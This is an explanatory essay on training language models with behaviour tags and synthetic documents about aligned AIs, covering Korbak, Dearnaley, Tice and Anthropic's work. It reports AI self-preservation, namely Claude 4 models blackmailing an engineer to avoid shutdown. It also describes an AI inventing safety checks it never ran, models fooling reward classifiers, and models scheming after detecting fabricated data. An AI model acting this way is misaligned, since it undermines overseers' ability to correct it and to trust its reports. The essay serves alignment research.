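Ordinary pretraining teaches the model P(x), the distribution of all its training text, so it produces bad sentences about as often as they appear in that text. Conditional training teaches it separate distributions for good and bad sentences, and the "good" tag then selects the distribution of good ones.

### Toxic comments, personal data and untidy code

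| Behaviour to avoid | Source of the tags |
|---|---|
| Toxic language | Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments |
| Revealing personal information | Scrubadub, which combines fixed patterns, such as those of phone numbers, with a model that recognises names |
| Python code that breaks the official style guide | pycodestyle, a program that checks code against the guide |

For each task, Korbak and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and sampled 4,096 texts from each. The average toxicity probability of the texts, as scored by Detoxify, was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training. Of the five methods they compared, conditional training was the only one that no other method beat on both behaviour and general ability in any task. Adding the tags only during later fine-tuning, on up to 1.6 billion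 tokens, reduced toxicity much less.

Other methods did better on some measures. Deleting bad files produced tidier Python and, according to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), better results on a programming test. The thesis also reports that directly lowering the probability of bad tokens made models more resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. It cites later work on toxicity that got good results from tagging only a fraction of the text.

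### What the classifier misses

The "good" tag means only that the text passed the classifier. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 sentences are toxic, and the classifier misses 100 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The "good" tag covers 97,020 harmless sentences and 100 toxic ones. A model that imitates this text perfectly will write a toxic sentence about once in a thousand, a tenth of the original rate. If all 100 missed sentences are sarcastic insults, the toxic sentences it writes will be sarcastic insults too.

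A test with the same classifier would miss these sentences again. Korbak and colleagues scored the models' texts with the same tools that had assigned the tags. Their toxicity result therefore shows that the model learned Detoxify's distinction very well, but not how often a careful reader would agree with Detoxify's tags. The Python task has less of this problem because the property is defined by rules that a program can check.

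The classifier's mistakes do limited harm because conditional training is a form of imitation. Unlike the training of Pang and colleagues' Sudoku policy, it therefore does not make rare mistakes common.

### Tags for deceit

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior*, proposed extending the method to traits that matter more for safety, such as deceit, power-seeking and criminality. Each trait would have its own opening and closing tags, and the developer would stop the model from producing the opening tag for deceit. The developer could also monitor the probability the model gave to that tag before the ban was applied, because a rise would suggest that the model was about to write something it classes as deceitful. Some bans could depend on the setting, so a developer might allow angry passages in fiction but not in customer service.

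Dearnaley argues that this reduces the problem to building a good classifier for deceit in existing text. He thinks that is much easier than catching a clever AI in a lie, because the people who wrote the text were not adapting to the classifier. He suggests using GPT-4 to label deceit, training a cheaper model to copy its labels, and studying a sample closely to find what kinds of deceit the classifier misses.

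Deceit is harder to tag than toxicity, however. An insult is usually visible in the sentence that contains it, but "I posted the parcel on Monday" is deceitful only if the writer knows the parcel is still on the desk. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time does not have that information, so it must rely on phrases such as "trust me". A model trained on its tags would learn to avoid those phrases, but could still write the lie about the parcel without producing the banned tag.

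Dearnaley also suggests running the classifiers on the finished model's output, but warns against using the results as a reward for reinforcement learning, since the model could learn to fool the classifiers. A model trained this way would be adapting to the classifiers, unlike the people who wrote old web pages.

### A corpus written by language models

In *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), Dearnaley proposes a training set made entirely of synthetic text. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that simple methods with more data and computing power tend to beat elaborate ones. Dearnaley calls an AI "aligned" if its basic motive is the well-being of humanity as a whole.

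He first considers a collection in which every character has this motive, but rejects it because a model trained on it would not understand real people. His collection therefore portrays people as they are and AIs as they should be. Everything an AI says, thinks or does appears between an opening and a closing AI tag, and a second pair of tags marks any person the AI quotes. Whenever a person behaves badly, an AI narrator comments on it. To use the model, the developer starts it inside an AI tag and stops it as soon as it produces the closing tag, so it never writes as an unsupervised human character.

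Dearnaley estimates that a very capable model might need a quadrillion tokens of such text, or about ten billion books. Language models would process the text about ten times over. Roughly a quarter of this processing would be writing, and the other three quarters would be reading for review, which includes grading, cross-checking and finding difficult cases. At GPT-4o's prices in 2024, $7.50 per million tokens written and $2.50 per million read, the cost is

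10 × 10¹⁵ × (0.25 × $7.50 + 0.75 × $2.50) / 10⁶ = $37.5 billion

Because reading is cheaper than writing, the review would take half of this budget.

### The manner of an aligned speaker

Korbak and colleagues used a classifier to tag text that nobody had written to earn a tag. In Dearnaley's synthetic collection, the tag comes first, and a generator writes a passage to go inside it. The AI tag therefore records what the generator was asked to write, and a passage can satisfy that request by sounding like an aligned AI.

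Suppose a prompt asks for a scene in which an aligned AI advises an engineer about a footbridge, and the generator writes: "I want to be completely open with you. People's safety comes first, so I have gone through the load figures twice, and the bridge can open." The AI sounds honest and caring, but nothing in the scene gives it access to load figures, so it is claiming a check it did not do. A student model trained on many such passages may learn that aligned AIs talk about openness and safety and also invent checks.

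A reviewer who looks for an aligned tone would approve the passage. A separated description would make the fault easier to see: "The AI says it checked the load figures twice. The scene gives it no way to see them." A labeller working from this description would not see the reassuring wording. Dearnaley's budget allows for this kind of review, but what the reviewers look for matters more than how much they read. The process would generate about 2.5 times as much text as it keeps, so if the reviewers overrate warm assurances, selection will make them more common.

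Even after accurate review, promises of openness could still strongly predict the AI tag. Starting the model's output inside that tag would then reliably make it sound like an aligned AI, but the model would behave like one only to the extent that it had learned to.

### Errors that every copy shares

Drawing on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a commenter on Dearnaley's post said that people who build such a collection will make systematic errors, and that help from language models will not remove them. The trained model might still learn the intended idea and ignore the errors, but in the commenter's view this would depend on what the model is inclined to learn, not on the data.

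The commenter added that copies of a model trained on the same data would share its errors. Dearnaley had suggested combining several imperfect models. If each of three models acts on the right motive 99% of the time and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about 0.03% of the time. But if half of each model's failures come from a flaw in the shared data that affects all three at once, at least two will fail together about 0.5% of the time, or about 17 times as often.

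Dearnaley accepted the point about copies and added correlated errors to the post's list of dangers. On the first point, he replied that every method based on human feedback or design has the same problem. He argued that the first model doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it is aligned enough to want to improve and capable enough to help find its own flaws, for example by re-editing the collection for its successor. The commenter answered that such self-correcting processes are notorious for failing in subtle ways, and that a model that has learned systematic errors as the truth is less likely than usual to find them.

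The evidence on related models supports the commenter. Even models from different companies make strongly correlated errors, and models trained on one synthetic collection would probably have more in common. Dearnaley's comparison with other methods is fair, but it does not make the errors any easier to find. His plan does give the model some outside evidence, because the human part of the collection could include real books and web pages, with AI comments added. The real texts could help a model detect synthetic passages that conflict with what people have written about honesty. They would help less with mistakes that people commonly make.

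### Synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea, without behaviour tags. It examined whether a model trained on synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations would come to behave like those AIs. The documents made up only about 1% of the training text.

Tice and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 write a test of 4,174 questions based on articles, podcast transcripts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question had an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is told to design its successor and must choose between giving it the developers' goals and making it loyal to the model's own goals. Six language models then wrote about 15 million documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each document portrayed an AI that faced a situation like one in the test, chose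 the option requested in the prompt and had reasons for rejecting the other. There were about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The 1,503 textbook questions had no documents, so that the researchers could see whether the documents' effect would carry over to them.

They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The table shows how often each chose the misaligned option before any further training:

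| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI. The textbook result also shows that the model did not need documents matched to each question. But the same generator wrote both sets of questions, and the labels on its options are requested labels too. In the question about the successor, the aligned option includes a concession that the AI's own preferences may not survive. If many aligned options contain such a concession, a student trained on text about self-sacrificing AIs could choose them by their wording. A classifier trained only on the options, like the hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI, would measure how well the wording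 predicts the labels.

In the main text, Tice and colleagues describe how they generated the documents, but they don't mention checking that each one portrays the requested choice or report how often it does. The fall from 45% to 9% shows that the documents as a whole had a strong effect, but not how many of the "aligned" ones portrayed good conduct and how many portrayed only a well-spoken AI.

### What survived later training

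All four models were then trained on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, both including safety examples. Tice and colleagues tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained with aligned documents chose the misaligned option for 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model pretrained with ordinary text, so the difference remained after the later training. In some settings, the model with aligned documents scored slightly worse than it had before that training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, while the documents were about deception and the pursuit of power.

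The model trained on text about misaligned AIs ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. This may be because early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for later training to target, which is close to Korbak and colleagues' reason for keeping bad text in the collection. However, other ways of adding the documents did cause lasting harm.

Adding aligned documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The models lost at most 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

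### Refusals, reasons and stories

Anthropic has used similar documents to train its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests models in invented situations that tempt an AI to misbehave. In one, the AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has information it could use to blackmail him. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because the safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in situations it had not covered, the models fell back on what pretraining text, including science fiction, had taught them to expect of an AI.

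The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples that resembled the tests, using a judge model to keep only those in which the AI resisted the temptation. The rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing examples by a preference model's scores worked even less well, apparently because that model assessed conduct in such situations poorly.

The responses improved when the generator had extra instructions, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. The AI in these examples made the same choice but explained its values, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the student learns the behaviour as its default. In conditional training, by contrast, the tag stays in the text and the good behaviour depends on it.

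The gap between 15% and 3% is relevant to the worry that students learn only a manner of speaking. Both sets of examples showed the right action and differed mainly in how the AI talked about it. A student that had learned only to talk about ethics would have gone on blackmailing people, and the tests would have counted that. But training on imitations of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment, so those students had learned something narrow.

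Another dataset did better in the broader assessment. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. Kutasov and colleagues built it from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave:

1. Claude divides the constitution into sections and invents difficult situations that bear on them.
2. It writes a user's message for each situation, then revises the message.
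3. It answers with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
4. It rereads the whole conversation next to the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Just 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, whereas it took about 85 million tokens of imitations of the tests to get the same result. The rate was 2% when the researchers left out the revision of the users' messages and 19% when they left out the rewriting of the answers. Almost all the benefit therefore came from correcting the answers, which a filter that keeps or discards finished answers cannot do.

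A longer pipeline produced the pretraining-style documents. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It drafts documents of each subtype with access to the constitution, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrites every draft. A final step scores each document for consistency with the constitution and removes those with low scores. The prompts also discourage repetition and forbid names that the generator overuses, such as Chen and Sarah. A large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models trained on the documents kept their lead through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

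The scoring step is not independent labelling, because the scorer is given the constitution and the document's purpose, and Claude also wrote and revised the text. Kutasov and colleagues do not report how many documents the filter removed or how often people agreed with its scores. Like Tice and colleagues, they measured the student's behaviour but not the accuracy of the labels on the data. They acknowledge that their results are specific to Anthropic's models, tests and training methods.

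### Whether a model might recognise the documents as fabricated

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), a forum post that calls its argument speculative, raises a different objection. Language models are good at recognising where a text comes from. A capable model might notice that millions of documents about virtuous AIs sound machine-written and that nothing else in its training text refers to them. It might then conclude that its developers had tried to control its view of the world. If it came to see itself as a familiar character from fiction, the child who rebels after discovering that its parents have lied, the documents would have produced the distrust and scheming they were meant to prevent.

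One commenter replied that no experiment supports this, and that a model has more reason to resent ordinary safety training, which changes its behaviour after the fact. The commenter also saw no need to deceive the model, since a developer could say that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose, and cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, which found that models learned about the same from a document whether or not its source seemed reliable. The post's author welcomed the idea of telling the model, but noted that the same study found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The study also used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion.

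Another commenter argued that timing protects the developer. A model in pretraining probably doesn't yet understand its own situation, and by the time it does, the documents have given later training a good starting point. Developers also use synthetic text for many other purposes, so the model would have little reason to single out these documents. The author replied that stories about how AIs behave make claims about the world, unlike text written to teach a skill.

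Anthropic's instructions to its generator partly answer the objection. They ask for realistic documents but forbid invented facts about the outside world, and the stories are plainly fiction. However, the instructions allow the generator to present a document as an Anthropic blog post, and a model could later learn that this is untrue.

A model could also recognise the documents without resenting anyone. It might learn that AIs behave well in texts of this kind but keep a different expectation for itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training, their models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap, which remained in Claude Opus 4.5, is consistent with that possibility, but it has other explanations, such as a general difficulty in getting a model to identify with a named character. A developer could test the role of fabrication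 by training two models on the same stories, labelling the stories as synthetic for only one model, and comparing how far the two answers differ in each.
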